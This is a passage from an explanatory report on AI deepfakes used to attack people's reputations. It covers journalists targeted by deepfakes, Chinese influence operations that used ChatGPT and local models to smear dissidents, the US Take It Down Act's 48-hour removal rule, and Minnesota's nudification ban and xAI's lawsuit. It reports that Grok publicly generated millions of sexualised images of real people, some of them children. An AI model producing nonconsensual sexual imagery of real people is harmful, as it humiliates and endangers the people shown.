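Other differences could make the effect stronger. Participants got the warning from researchers who had no reason to protect Carter, whereas real audiences often hear the first denial from the accused person, after they have discussed the recording with each other. They may also keep hearing about the recording for months, as Eiswert's community did.

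An experiment reported by the psychology news site PsyPost tracked for a week how people reacted to deepfakes of politicians. Fact-checks made participants even less likely to think the videos were real, but they did not repair the politicians' reputations. General media literacy lessons made almost no difference. Seeing the videos repeatedly did not make the claims more believable.

By the end of the week, however, most of the negative feeling had faded. That is more reassuring for a candidate whose election is months away than for an employee whose hearing is tomorrow. It also suggests that employers could benefit from waiting a week before deciding, which would give the first reaction time to weaken and experts time to examine the recording. The target may still need protection during that week, and the feeling may take longer to fade outside an experiment, where people keep hearing about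 the accusation from colleagues and seeing it in search results.

The target needs to show that the video is fake, but these findings suggest that people who accept this may still think less of the target. A director could ask the board to say openly that it will disregard the recording in its decision, which is a more specific commitment than agreeing that the recording is false. No experiment described here tested whether this works.

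### Journalists as targets

Journalists are in an unusual position because their work depends on the trust of a large audience, and attackers often have a personal reason to single them out. Between December 2023 and December 2025, Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation, identified at least 100 journalists in 27 countries targeted by deepfakes. RSF's *Dealing with Deepfakes (1/3)* (2026) divides the threat into three kinds.

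The most common fakes of journalists use a trusted face to sell a product or lure people to a fraudulent link. Like the scam that used Martin Lewis's face, these aren't reputational attacks in the strict sense, but they can still harm the journalist, who may first learn of the fake from angry strangers who have lost money.

The second spreads political falsehoods, either by using a journalist's credibility or by discrediting the journalist. In September 2025 a Facebook video altered the face and voice of the Portuguese presenter Pedro Benevides so that he seemed to accuse his government of conspiring with drug companies during the pandemic. In September 2023, during the media blackout before Slovakia's election, a synthetic recording spread that appeared to capture the journalist Monika Todova and a party leader discussing how to rig the vote. The Slovak case predates the period RSF counted,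 but it shows that one fake can target a journalist, a politician and an election together.

The third kind is harassment, in which the makers want to humiliate more than deceive. RSF mentions journalists shown as pigs or jihadists, and women placed in fake pornographic scenes. Groups that already hate the journalists then use the images in wider smear campaigns.

According to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Target Journalists, Especially Women, Worldwide*, an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, 74% of the cases RSF documented targeted women. RSF collected known cases rather than a random sample, and it cautions that its count is not exhaustive (Ground News, *Analysis of 100 Deepfakes*, 2026). One journalist can be the subject of hundreds of fake posts, so a count of 100 journalists can represent more than 100 fakes.

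The 74% doesn't show that women journalists are three times as likely as men to be targeted, because that depends on how many women and men work in the jobs that attract deepfakes, particularly television presenting. The figure also combines scams with sexual forgeries, which probably differ in how often they target women. Results also depend heavily on what researchers count. Free Press Unlimited's *AI-Driven violence threatens journalists’ safety and press freedom* analysed 58 AI incidents involving journalists and classified only five as sexual deepfakes.

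A UN Women study surveyed more than 640 women in public roles, including journalists and activists, in 119 countries in late 2025 (Euronews, 2026). Of these, 6%, or about 40 women, said they had been targeted with deepfakes or manipulated images. Twice as many had had personal images shared without their consent. To avoid abuse, 41% censored themselves on social media. Most of these women must not have been targeted with deepfakes, since only 6% of those surveyed had been.

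Journalists have an advantage over most targets because they can reach the public themselves. RSF's *Dealing with Deepfakes (2/3)* (2026) recommends warning the public, protecting the journalist, documenting the attack and reporting the content. A newspaper can do all of this for its staff, but a freelancer has to do most of it alone.

Davila, a journalist quoted in UN Women's *‘The goal is silence’* (2026), hired lawyers, tracked the abusive posts and sent many letters. When platforms deleted accounts, new ones took their place. She said "the victim is the one making the effort to correct it". Only 14% of the women journalists and media workers in the UN Women survey had taken action against the perpetrators, their enablers or an employer.

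### Governments that single people out

The ChatGPT user who wanted to discredit Takaichi also edited reports on what Chinese officials called "cyber special operations", which combined a government's resources with attacks on particular people. According to one report, 300 operators in a single province worked on influence operations. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations into such campaigns, calling the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained".

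The user mentioned more than 100 tactics, some of which OpenAI could match with material online.

| Target | What the user said operators did | What outsiders could find |
|---|---|---|
| Jie Lijian, a dissident | Posted a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone in large numbers | Voice of America had reported such posts from August 2023, and an X account called itself his funeral committee |
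| Wang Dan and two other dissidents | Invented claims that tied all three to a sex scandal | Posts on Reddit, YouTube and other sites, starting around mid-2023, that always named the three together |
| Hui Bo, a critic on X | Provoked him into arguments, filed thousands of complaints about his replies and created dozens of lookalike accounts | X had restricted his account by late November 2025, and searches showed the lookalikes first |
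| Unnamed critics inside China | Might make false accusations to an employer or landlord, or put up posters in a critic's home town | Nothing |

The last row of the table is the closest to an ordinary reputational attack. A landlord who gets a visit from the police may evict a tenant out of fear, even without believing the accusation. Unlike the other tactics, which leave posts that an investigator can find years later, a conversation with a landlord leaves only a witness who has good reason to keep quiet.

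AI had a smaller part in these operations than OpenAI's involvement might suggest. The user mainly asked ChatGPT to edit reports, and the posts OpenAI found did not seem to come from its models. The reports mention operators running Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers and attaching AI-made "screenshots" to false complaints about dissidents. OpenAI's account does not show that AI produced the fake obituary, which dates from 2023.

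Insults may silence a dissident even if almost nobody else reads them. Most of the public posts attracted little notice. In one update, the user counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or less than 0.3%, had more than 300 shares or comments. Yet other reports described dissidents who lost followers, posted less or gave up entirely. Whoever wrote these reports had an incentive to impress their superiors, but OpenAI argues that the claims should be taken seriously because the operators also harassed people in person.

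Mass influence operations can also target individuals. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. Most of their output was about the cost of American data centres, but they also asked OpenAI's models for information about Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", and for short comments insulting him. The models refused to write personal attacks on Li. OpenAI rated the activity Category 1.

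One X account in a second network described in that report had shared images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, taking drugs. Accounts from an earlier Chinese operation had posted the same images, but OpenAI did not consider this enough to prove a connection.

The two kinds of attack also share techniques. According to Bot Mutiny, the Russian operators in Latin America claimed to have used an email address made to look like a regional education office's. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they also made fake leaked documents. A forged document sent from an official-looking address would work equally well against a school principal.

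Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists influence operations and surveillance among seven areas of harm. A government that collects information about a critic to smear them does both. Companies can refuse such requests and close accounts, but the operators of the campaign against Takaichi used something else when they were refused. Outside its own service, a company can also see only what is public. OpenAI could confirm the hashtag, but it could not check what an officer had told someone's employer.

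## The 48-hour removal rule for platforms in the United States

Platforms usually decide for themselves whether to take down material that attacks someone. Since 19 May 2026, however, the US Take It Down Act has required them to remove intimate images, real or AI-made, that were published without the consent of the person shown. The Act gives them 48 hours to do so. It also created the crime of which James Strahler was the first person convicted.

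### What a platform must do

The removal rule in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers any website, app or other online service that is open to the public and mainly carries its users' own posts, messages, pictures, games or recordings. It also covers services that regularly publish non-consensual intimate imagery as part of their business, even if users post none of it. Broadband providers and sites that mostly choose their own content, such as a news site with a comment section, are exempt. Email is also exempt, so the rule doesn't cover a forgery that someone emails to the target's boss.

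The person in the image, or someone they authorise, must send a written request with:

- a physical or electronic signature;
- enough information for the platform to find the image;
- a brief statement that they believe in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any information that would help the platform judge this;
- contact details.

The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after receiving the request. It must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies", and it must explain in plain language how to make a request.

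These conditions are easier to meet than those for a prosecution, since the person doesn't have to show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The rule also arguably covers fakes too crude to count as digital forgeries under the criminal part, because it applies to intimate depictions in general.

A platform that removes material in good faith, because it appeared to be an unlawfully published intimate image, isn't liable for the removal even if the image turns out to be lawful.

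Victims have no right to sue a platform under this part of the Act. They have to rely on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can seek civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC normally has little power over nonprofits, but Congress gave it authority over them for this rule.

The agency had pursued sites of this kind before. In 2018 it accused EMP Media of breaking consumer protection law by disclosing people's intimate images and personal information without consent. That law set no deadline for removing an image.

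In its guidance for businesses, the FTC advises platforms to number every request, tell people when the image is gone, and explain any refusal. It also reminds them that the Act protects people who have no account. For example, a forgery on a gaming site may show the face of a woman who has never heard of the site.

### Letters, a complaint site and no known penalties

In the week before the deadline, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their obligations. On 19 May, the FTC opened TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can report a platform that ignored a valid request or offers no way to make one (FTC, 2026), though the agency can't delete anything itself. A complaint can list up to five images on the same platform, and people don't need to list duplicates.

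On 20 May the FTC announced warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. It said the companies appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. The FTC (2026) told each company that the letter was not a formal finding and asked it to contact the agency within 48 hours to discuss a plan for complying.

*Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026), a Harvard paper on how victims report intimate images, finds it unclear how the Act applies to AI companies that build image-generating tools but don't host users' posts. A tool that returns a picture only to the customer who requested it may display nothing that could be removed under the 48-hour rule. The FTC could argue that these companies "make available" non-consensual imagery in the regular course of business, but a court would have to agree.

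No lawsuit or fine against a platform under the removal rule was publicly known by early December 2026, more than six months after enforcement began. In September the FTC was still publicising the complaint site through a consumer alert, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and it scheduled a December event for librarians about the Act. Its October lawsuit over "sextortion relief" services concerned deceptive promises to victims, not the removal rule.

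Investigations often take longer than six months, and the large platforms may be complying. Political favoritism is another possible explanation. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, predicted in May that platforms close to the Trump administration, particularly X, might face few consequences whatever they did, while companies with less political protection hurried to look cooperative.

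Figures on requests and removals would help to test these explanations, but none had emerged by early December either. The Act doesn't require platforms to publish any. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asked them to add the numbers to the transparency reports that many already issue once or twice a year. Its list includes:

- how many requests a platform received and what share it rejected;
- the average time to removal;
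- how many removals it later reversed;
- whether it lets the person who posted the image appeal.

Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reports that advocates for victims also want to know how platforms decide which images to remove. They fear that platforms will apply the rule inconsistently and leave too many images up. Omny Miranda Martone, who runs the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, expected lawsuits to give the FTC a chance to clarify this.

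### Finding the form

The best independent check so far, Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, reviewed 16 apps and sites three times between 12 and 19 May to see whether they had reporting forms. By the deadline, all but Apple had some way to report an AI-made intimate image. Apple's App Store let users report an app for pornography but had no dedicated form for such images.

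Some forms were hard to find. Bluesky put the option under "Adult content" and seemed to require an account. Snapchat's app had no option that mentioned deepfakes, and TikTok had a suitable form on the web but apparently not in the app. Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, found that when victims search for the official forms, ads for paid services can push them down the results, and some of those services don't specialise in this kind of abuse.

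Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search as a victim would. They found it burdensome, unclear and likely to retraumatise people. They also found that most of the platforms kept a reported image visible while reviewing the request, and they criticise hiding an image only from the person who reported it. This is nearly useless in a reputational attack, because the target's employer and relatives can still see the image. One of the three researchers, Cailin Crockett, has consulted for StopNCII, a service for victims, and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a victim helpline, so she knows the problem closely and has a point of view on it.

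Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* argues that victims should be able to request removal without opening an account or looking at the image again. A report button beside the image is convenient for other users, but victims have to see the image again to use it.

Neither review measured how quickly platforms act, and the nearest evidence predates the rule. In 2024, researchers reported deepfake nudes to X as non-consensual images, and X did not remove them. Copyright notices about similar images did lead to removals. Platforms already had a strong reason to act on copyright notices, because prompt removal protects them from potentially ruinous damages. The Take It Down Act now also financially penalizes platforms for ignoring reports of intimate images, so the 2024 test may not describe what X does today. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test since May 2026.

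### Matching copies by fingerprint

A victim who reports an image to one site may still find it on others. StopNCII, a free service run by the Revenge Porn Helpline in Britain, tries to block the image on several sites at once. The victim selects the image on their own phone or computer, and the service calculates a digital fingerprint, a short code that represents the image. It sends only the fingerprint to participating platforms, which compare it with users' uploads and block matches. The FTC encourages platforms that remove an image to share its fingerprint with StopNCII if it shows an adult, or with a similar service at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children if it shows a minor.

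The main weakness of fingerprint matching is altered copies. The simplest kind of fingerprint changes completely if anything in the file changes, so even a copy that an app has automatically compressed will not match. Other fingerprints record the broad pattern of light and dark in a picture, so a resized copy gets almost the same fingerprint. The platform treats two of these fingerprints as a match if they differ by less than a set limit, but larger alterations can take a copy past it. If the platform raises the limit, it catches more altered copies but also starts to block unrelated pictures.

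AI adds a problem that better matching can't solve. Two forgeries made from the same portrait are different pictures with different fingerprints, so a victim of someone as prolific as Strahler would have to find and submit every picture that showed her. Techdirt's article makes the same point about removal requests, calling the burden on victims undeniable but possibly unavoidable because a platform can't tell from a picture alone whether the person in it consented.

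The Act requires platforms to do less than the technology allows. An altered copy arguably isn't "identical", so a platform might lawfully leave it up until someone reports it separately. *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, notes that it is still unclear what "reasonable efforts" to find copies involve. A platform may also object on constitutional grounds to searching for copies at all. Techdirt points out that the older federal law on child sexual abuse material explicitly doesn't require platforms to search for it, for constitutional reasons that could apply here too.

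Unlike removal, fingerprints can work before anyone publishes the image. The Malaysian politicians, for example, had the blackmailers' stills in their inboxes and could have submitted them. But fingerprints only protect against the same picture appearing on a participating platform, and someone without a copy of the forgery can't use the service.

### False requests, lawful pictures and encrypted chats

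The strongest complaints about the rule concern false requests. Platforms don't have to verify a claim or the identity of the person making it, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. The Act gives people no right to appeal a removal or have their post restored, although copyright law has a procedure for this. The Act also sets no penalty for bad-faith requests.

The incentives all favour removal. If a platform thinks a request is false but estimates a one in 500 chance of a fine for leaving the image up, the expected cost of leaving it up is $53,088 ÷ 500, or about $106. That is far more than a platform earns from an ordinary post, and removing the image costs almost nothing. A platform that acts on this calculation will delete pictures it believes are lawful. Pfefferkorn described the incentive to Indicator as "remove it, remove it, remove it".

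Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that nonconsensual intimate images do serious harm, mostly to women, but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". She is particularly concerned for trans people, sex workers whose pictures are consensual, and political speech that the administration dislikes. President Trump added to the last concern when he told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too".

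The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' advocacy group, has warned that the removal process is "highly susceptible to abuse" because it has no safeguard against false complaints, and that people whose lawful posts are removed may have no recourse.

The Chinese operators whom OpenAI described already use false complaints against dissidents, and the Act gives them another way to file such complaints. A penalty for bad-faith complaints would do little to stop officials abroad, though it might deter a jealous former partner in the United States. An appeal would help in either case.

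Supporters emphasise that the rule gives victims an option they lacked before. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act*, Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar present the removal process as a guarantee that victims can ask for intimate pictures to be taken down. Ferguson called it a form of recourse against exploitation and extortion. The 2024 test of X supports them, since X apparently ignored reports of deepfake nudes when it was free to do so. Supporters can also point out that many platforms already remove such images voluntarily and have handled copyright notices for years. Meta told Indicator that it had complied for several months before the deadline.

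The two sides disagree partly because they focus on different mistakes. Wrongly deleting a post usually does less harm than leaving a sexual forgery online, which favours a fast rule. But Congress could have included an appeal in a fast rule. Platforms could remove an image within 48 hours and let the person who posted it contest the decision afterwards, and they are already free to offer this.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act exempts email but not private messaging, and the FTC lists messaging apps among the services it expects to be covered. But a company can't search encrypted chats, such as those on WhatsApp, for copies of an image. Perkins Coie's *Another Take on the TAKE IT DOWN Act* describes criticism of the removal rules from both privacy and free speech advocates. Critics fear that companies might weaken encryption to comply. The Act gives companies some protection because it requires only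 reasonable efforts to remove "known" copies, and a company doesn't know about files it can't read.

An image sent in a private message also may not count as "published" on the platform. If it doesn't, the rule would not have covered the pictures that Strahler sent directly to his victims' mothers and coworkers. The FTC's guidance lists messages among the places where intimate content may appear, so the agency seems to think the rule covers them.

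### What 48 hours can and can't prevent

The duty covers only intimate images, so it would not have applied to the Pikesville recording, the fake news bulletin about Catherine Connolly, or the article about Scott Shambaugh. Techdirt notes that bikini and lingerie pictures also fall outside the definition of an intimate image, although Grok was producing such pictures of real women at the start of 2026. Platforms can remove them under their own rules.

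Even for images that qualify, the deadline may come too late. The Act allows 48 hours, about four times as long as the Connolly video stayed on Facebook. That period starts only with a valid request, so the image can also stay up while the victim discovers it and finds the form.

A simple calculation shows when this matters. Suppose a new image's viewing rate halves every *h* hours. After *t* hours online, it has received a fraction 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*) of all the views it will ever get. In the table, the victim finds and reports the image one day after it appears. The halving times are invented.

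| Time for the viewing rate to halve | Share of views before removal, if the platform takes 48 hours | Share of views before removal, if the platform takes 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| 1 day | 88% | 53% |
| 1 week | 26% | 10% |
| 30 days | 7% | 2% |

A post that spreads through a school or an office probably belongs near the top of the table, where the rule does little. Even a two-hour deadline would come too late if the victim takes a day to notice the post. An album on a pornography site belongs nearer the bottom because people find it gradually through searches, and removal within 48 hours would prevent most of its views. The calculations also assume that nobody has saved a copy and reposted it.

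Removal could therefore help victims most with people they haven't met yet. One harm reported in Techdirt, from research on nudification tools, is the fear that the images will appear whenever someone looks the victim up, including an employer or a new partner. Removal can stop the next employer from finding the images, though it can't change the minds of people who saw them on the first day.

Some images will stay up whatever the deadline. Indicator notes that many circulate on sites unlikely to take the law seriously, or in private groups through disappearing messages that victims can't see. A victim who can't get into such a group can't identify the image well enough to request its removal.

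Britain also plans to require the removal of reported images within 48 hours, through an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, according to Harlan and colleagues. Britain, South Korea and Australia have gone further than the United States by making it a crime to create such an image. The Take It Down Act punishes only publishing a forgery or threatening to publish it. An American who learns that a colleague has made one but not yet shown it to anyone has nothing to ask a platform to remove and, unless a state law applies, may have no crime to report.

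## Minnesota's ban on tools that undress people in photographs

The federal duty to remove an image starts only after someone has published it. In 2026 Minnesota tried to act before publication by banning companies from offering tools that undress people in photographs. Its legislature passed the ban a few months after the scandal over Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the social network X.

### Three million images in eleven days

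From late December 2025, X users could reply to a stranger's photograph, ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and get the result as a public reply. A nudification app returns its picture privately to the customer, who decides whether to share it, but Grok made and published the fake image in one step, often under the target's own post, where friends and colleagues might see it.

TIME's estimate of 6,700 images an hour came from the researcher Genevieve Oh, who examined 24 hours of posts by Grok's account. In March, RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, told a Minnesota House committee about a study with a higher estimate, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The study covered the tool's first 11 days and estimated that 65% of the images, or about 3 million, were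 photorealistic and sexualised. That is 190 a minute. About 23,000 of them showed children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X sued in 2023, made that estimate by extrapolating from a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million. Its rate is 11,400 an hour, 70% above Oh's, partly because the two counted different things. The group included pictures of people in swimwear and didn't examine what users had asked for, so its total includes images of invented people and of users who edited pictures of themselves. The figure for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could shift it by a fifth in either direction.

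On 9 January 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok's account. On 14 January it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened formal investigations that month. xAI now says that Grok Imagine, its image tool, has "rigorous protections" against such pictures, and it has begun suing users it accuses of evading them, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

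In its complaint against Minnesota, xAI said that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It gave these figures to show that it enforces its rules, but the state cited them as proof that the rules don't stop people.

Some of the people in the pictures have sued xAI. Five children brought a class action in California, and two Arkansas families say users made sexual images of their daughters. A British member of parliament who had criticised Musk is suing over fake images showing her drugged and prepared for a sexual assault.

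### One man, more than 80 women

Minnesota's bill came before the Grok scandal. Legislators introduced it in 2025, after a group of women learned that a man they knew had used AI to make pornographic images of them. Three of the women testified in February 2026.

Jessica Guistolise said the man, a friend of over 20 years, had used a family photograph from her private Facebook account and had done the same to more than 80 other women. Molly Kelley, who was six months pregnant when she found out, stopped going to work because she didn't know where the pictures were. Megan Hurley missed two months of work and went into debt, partly because she was helping to identify and notify the others.

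Guistolise told the committee that she looks around restaurants and wonders who knows. She also expects to have to tell future employers about the pictures, because she can't be sure that employers won't find them. The forgeries could disrupt the women's working lives even if the women knew of no one who had seen them, which makes these cases hard to fit under laws against sharing. Kelley later told FOX 9, in *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law*, that "the harm here is at creation".

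The House passed the bill 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026). Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May, and it took effect on 1 August. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* calls it the first outright ban on the technology by a US state, although Texas and California already had laws aimed at companies that run such services.

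### Who must do what

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72, H.F. No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users access, download or use it to "nudify" an image or video, and from nudifying one on a user's behalf. It also bans advertising or promoting such a service.

To nudify is to alter or generate a picture so that it meets two conditions:

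- It shows an "intimate part" of an identifiable person that the original picture did not show.
- It is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part is theirs.

The law uses the definition of "intimate part" in the state's criminal code on sexual assault, which includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. A person is identifiable if they or anyone else can recognise them in the picture, or if personal information appears with it. The ban doesn't apply to tools that require "technical skill", meaning that a human creator substantially shapes the output with their own skill and judgement. That exempts someone who edits a picture by hand in Photoshop.

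The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, more than nine times the federal maximum for ignoring a removal request. The penalties go into an account for crime victims, according to *Nudification technology*, a summary by the legislature's research staff (Davis and Pampuch, 2026). People shown in the pictures can also sue for up to three times their losses, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

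The company pays these penalties, not the person who typed the request. James Strahler used AI services that other people ran, but he was the only defendant in the Ohio prosecution. Under a law like Minnesota's, each service that made a realistic forgery for him could be penalized too. Other state and federal laws still punish users who share the picture.

RAINN told legislators that more than half of victims don't know who made the images, which makes pursuing the toolmaker attractive. But these victims usually can't identify the tool either, because tracing it normally requires the device of the person who made the images. The attorney general has an easier task, since his staff can upload a test photograph to a tool and check the result.

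The law also does not require proof that the company knew or should have known what a user was doing, although most penalties for harmful content do. A company that prohibits nudification and blocks most attempts still breaks the law if it misses one.

### Delay and harm in X.AI v. Ellison

xAI sued Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. Two days later it asked for a temporary restraining order, which stops enforcement for a short time, and a preliminary injunction, which would stop it until the lawsuit ended.

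Judge Donovan Frank refused the restraining order on 31 July. In his *Order*, Frank (2026) wrote that xAI had filed the motion nearly three months after the governor signed the law and three days before it took effect, and that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate".

Frank also refused the injunction on 4 September. An injunction requires irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later award of money couldn't put right, and he reasoned that a company that truly feared such harm would have sued sooner. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his finding that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State". AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that follows the court file, notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its free-speech claim. Neither refusal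 therefore meant that the law was constitutional.

xAI appealed the same day. Frank then declined to suspend the law during the appeal, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, and the company turned to the Eighth Circuit. On 2 October the appeals court granted the injunction that Frank had refused. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

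The order is surprising given the same court's recent decisions. In February the court let Minnesota keep enforcing its election-deepfake law, partly because a challenger had waited 16 months. In another 2026 case, *Maixner v. Eidsness*, it reversed an injunction because the trial judge had assumed that any free-speech claim involves irreparable harm. xAI's delay was much shorter than 16 months, and the company disputes that it delayed at all. The panel gave no reasons, but judges deciding whether to suspend a law during an appeal normally also consider who is likely to win, so the panel may have found the free-speech argument serious.

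The order's scope is also unclear. News reports describe the law as on hold, but xAI had asked Frank to bar enforcement only against itself. The attorney general is the only defendant, so the order may not prevent a victim from suing a company directly. The appeal was still pending on 4 November, when Kosseff (2026) wrote about it in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*.

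### The argument over breadth

xAI accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes of others without consent. Its case is that the law is overbroad. Under that doctrine a court can strike down a law that punishes some unprotected speech if it would also silence too much lawful speech. The table sets out xAI's main objections and the state's replies, as the attorney general's memorandum gives them.

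| xAI's objection | The state's answer |
|---|---|
| The law covers pictures with no nudity, such as a man without a shirt | The harm lies in showing a body part that the person had chosen to cover in that picture |
| It has no exception for politics, journalism, art or medicine | People can make the same picture by other means, and obvious parody fails the realism test |
| It bans pictures that the person in them agreed to | A consenting adult can take a real nude photograph |
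| A company is liable even if it forbids nudification and enforces the rule | xAI can detect illegal use and has still not stopped it |
| Existing laws on sharing such images restrict less speech | Those laws work only after the harm, and only if someone finds the image |

The state's most ambitious argument is that the First Amendment hardly applies, because an image generator is a tool and providing one isn't speech. It compares nudification tools to lock picks, citing a court that said selling lock picks has nothing to do with reading the books behind the lock. xAI relies on cases involving other tools, such as a 1983 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. The state replies that newspapers were speaking for themselves, whereas xAI's users create the pictures and xAI says it forbids the ones at issue.

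Minnesota's ban is much harder to defend if it regulates what pictures may show rather than a tool, because it must then pass strict scrutiny. If it regulates a tool, the state has to show only that the ban serves a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

In Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026), Mike Masnick has no sympathy for Grok but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". He compares it with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images without consent. The state's supreme court upheld that law under strict scrutiny in 2020 because it covered only speech that was very likely to cause harm and had clear exceptions. The nudification ban applies even when the person pictured consents, and its only exemption is for technical skill. Masnick adds that a ban limited to AI-made sexual images of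 children might have survived, and that a bad law lets Musk pose as a martyr for free speech.

Some of the state's answers support him. Asked about a satirical picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman, the attorney general's office said it would be acceptable if someone made it without automatic tools, for instance in Photoshop. That comes close to admitting the AI version could be illegal if it looked real enough. The state's answer on consent is even weaker. A woman about to have breast reconstruction might want a realistic preview of the result, which she can't photograph because it doesn't exist yet.

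The state's argument that existing laws fall short is stronger. The Take It Down Act and Minnesota's own deepfake statute both deal with sharing. The state compares rules on sharing to setting out buckets in a flooding room instead of fixing the leak. The women who testified in February asked for a law that would have stopped the man from making the pictures.

xAI's lawyers suggested at a hearing in August that Minnesota should borrow its definitions from those two laws and add exceptions for speech such as parody, according to FOX 9. An exception for consent would cost the state almost nothing. A narrower definition would cost more, because much of what Grok produced in the winter was bikini pictures, which the federal definition of an intimate image leaves out. By including the inner thigh and breast, Minnesota's definition reaches many of them, along with the shirtless politician. A legislature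 that wants to ban the first without the second probably has to define the offence by consent and purpose, which an automatic filter can't easily judge.

Free-speech advocates are not all on xAI's side. The ACLU of Minnesota's *HF 1606* (2026) supported the bill in February.

Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar, thinks the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. The Supreme Court considered a similar question in 1959, after Los Angeles punished a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without proving that he knew what was in it. The court struck the rule down because booksellers who could be punished for books they hadn't read would stock only books they had read. An image company that risks $500,000 each time its filter fails has the same reason to block lawful pictures. But Grok generates the pictures itself, while a bookseller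 sells books that other people wrote.

### Seizures in Manhattan and bans in Europe

Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, took a different approach in September, when he seized the domains of 12 sites. Seizing a domain, the address that directs a browser to a site's server, stops visitors from reaching the site by that address. It doesn't by itself erase the pictures or catch the owner, who may have a spare domain ready.

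Seizure still has advantages over Minnesota's approach. It works even when nobody can identify the site's owner, while a $500,000 fine does little to deter an anonymous operator abroad. It also raises fewer free-speech problems when the site sells finished forgeries, since prosecutors can point to particular pictures of particular people. But it happens only after the site has put the pictures on sale.

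Minnesota's ban may work best against well-known companies with offices, lawyers and other products to protect, even though they are the most likely to have rules against nudification already. eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* reports that the law had changed what Grok would do by the time of Frank's September ruling, and predicts that users in different states will get different versions of the same product. Grok refused FOX 9's requests in August, but some other apps were still making explicit images. The law's advertising clause could matter more for those apps, because a company that places or promotes an ad is easier to find than the one that runs the app. RAINN told legislators that such services advertise on mainstream social media with slogans like "Undress Any Girl You Want".

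Britain's government announced in December 2025 that it would make it a crime to create or supply nudification tools, whereas Minnesota relies on civil penalties. In 2026 the European Parliament backed a ban on such tools as an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. An EU-wide ban would apply to a far larger market than Minnesota's, and a company would find it harder to disable a feature only in the EU than only in Minnesota.

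### Models on people's own computers

All of these measures depend on an intermediary between the user and the model, such as a company, an app store or a domain owner. But anyone can download some image models, along with the software to run them, and use them offline. No company then sees the request or can refuse it, and the model keeps working even if the site that offered it disappears.

Minnesota's law forbids letting a user "download" software to nudify, so a site that distributes a model built for that purpose would probably be breaking it. The law is less clear about general-purpose models. A developer that publishes one can't see what people later do with it or take it back, and because the law has no knowledge requirement, a court could read it as forbidding the release of any model that can be used to undress someone in a photograph. The developer could rely on the exemption for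 technical skill, since setting up a model at home takes some. But the exemption concerns skill in shaping the picture, and a user may only need to type a sentence once the software is running.

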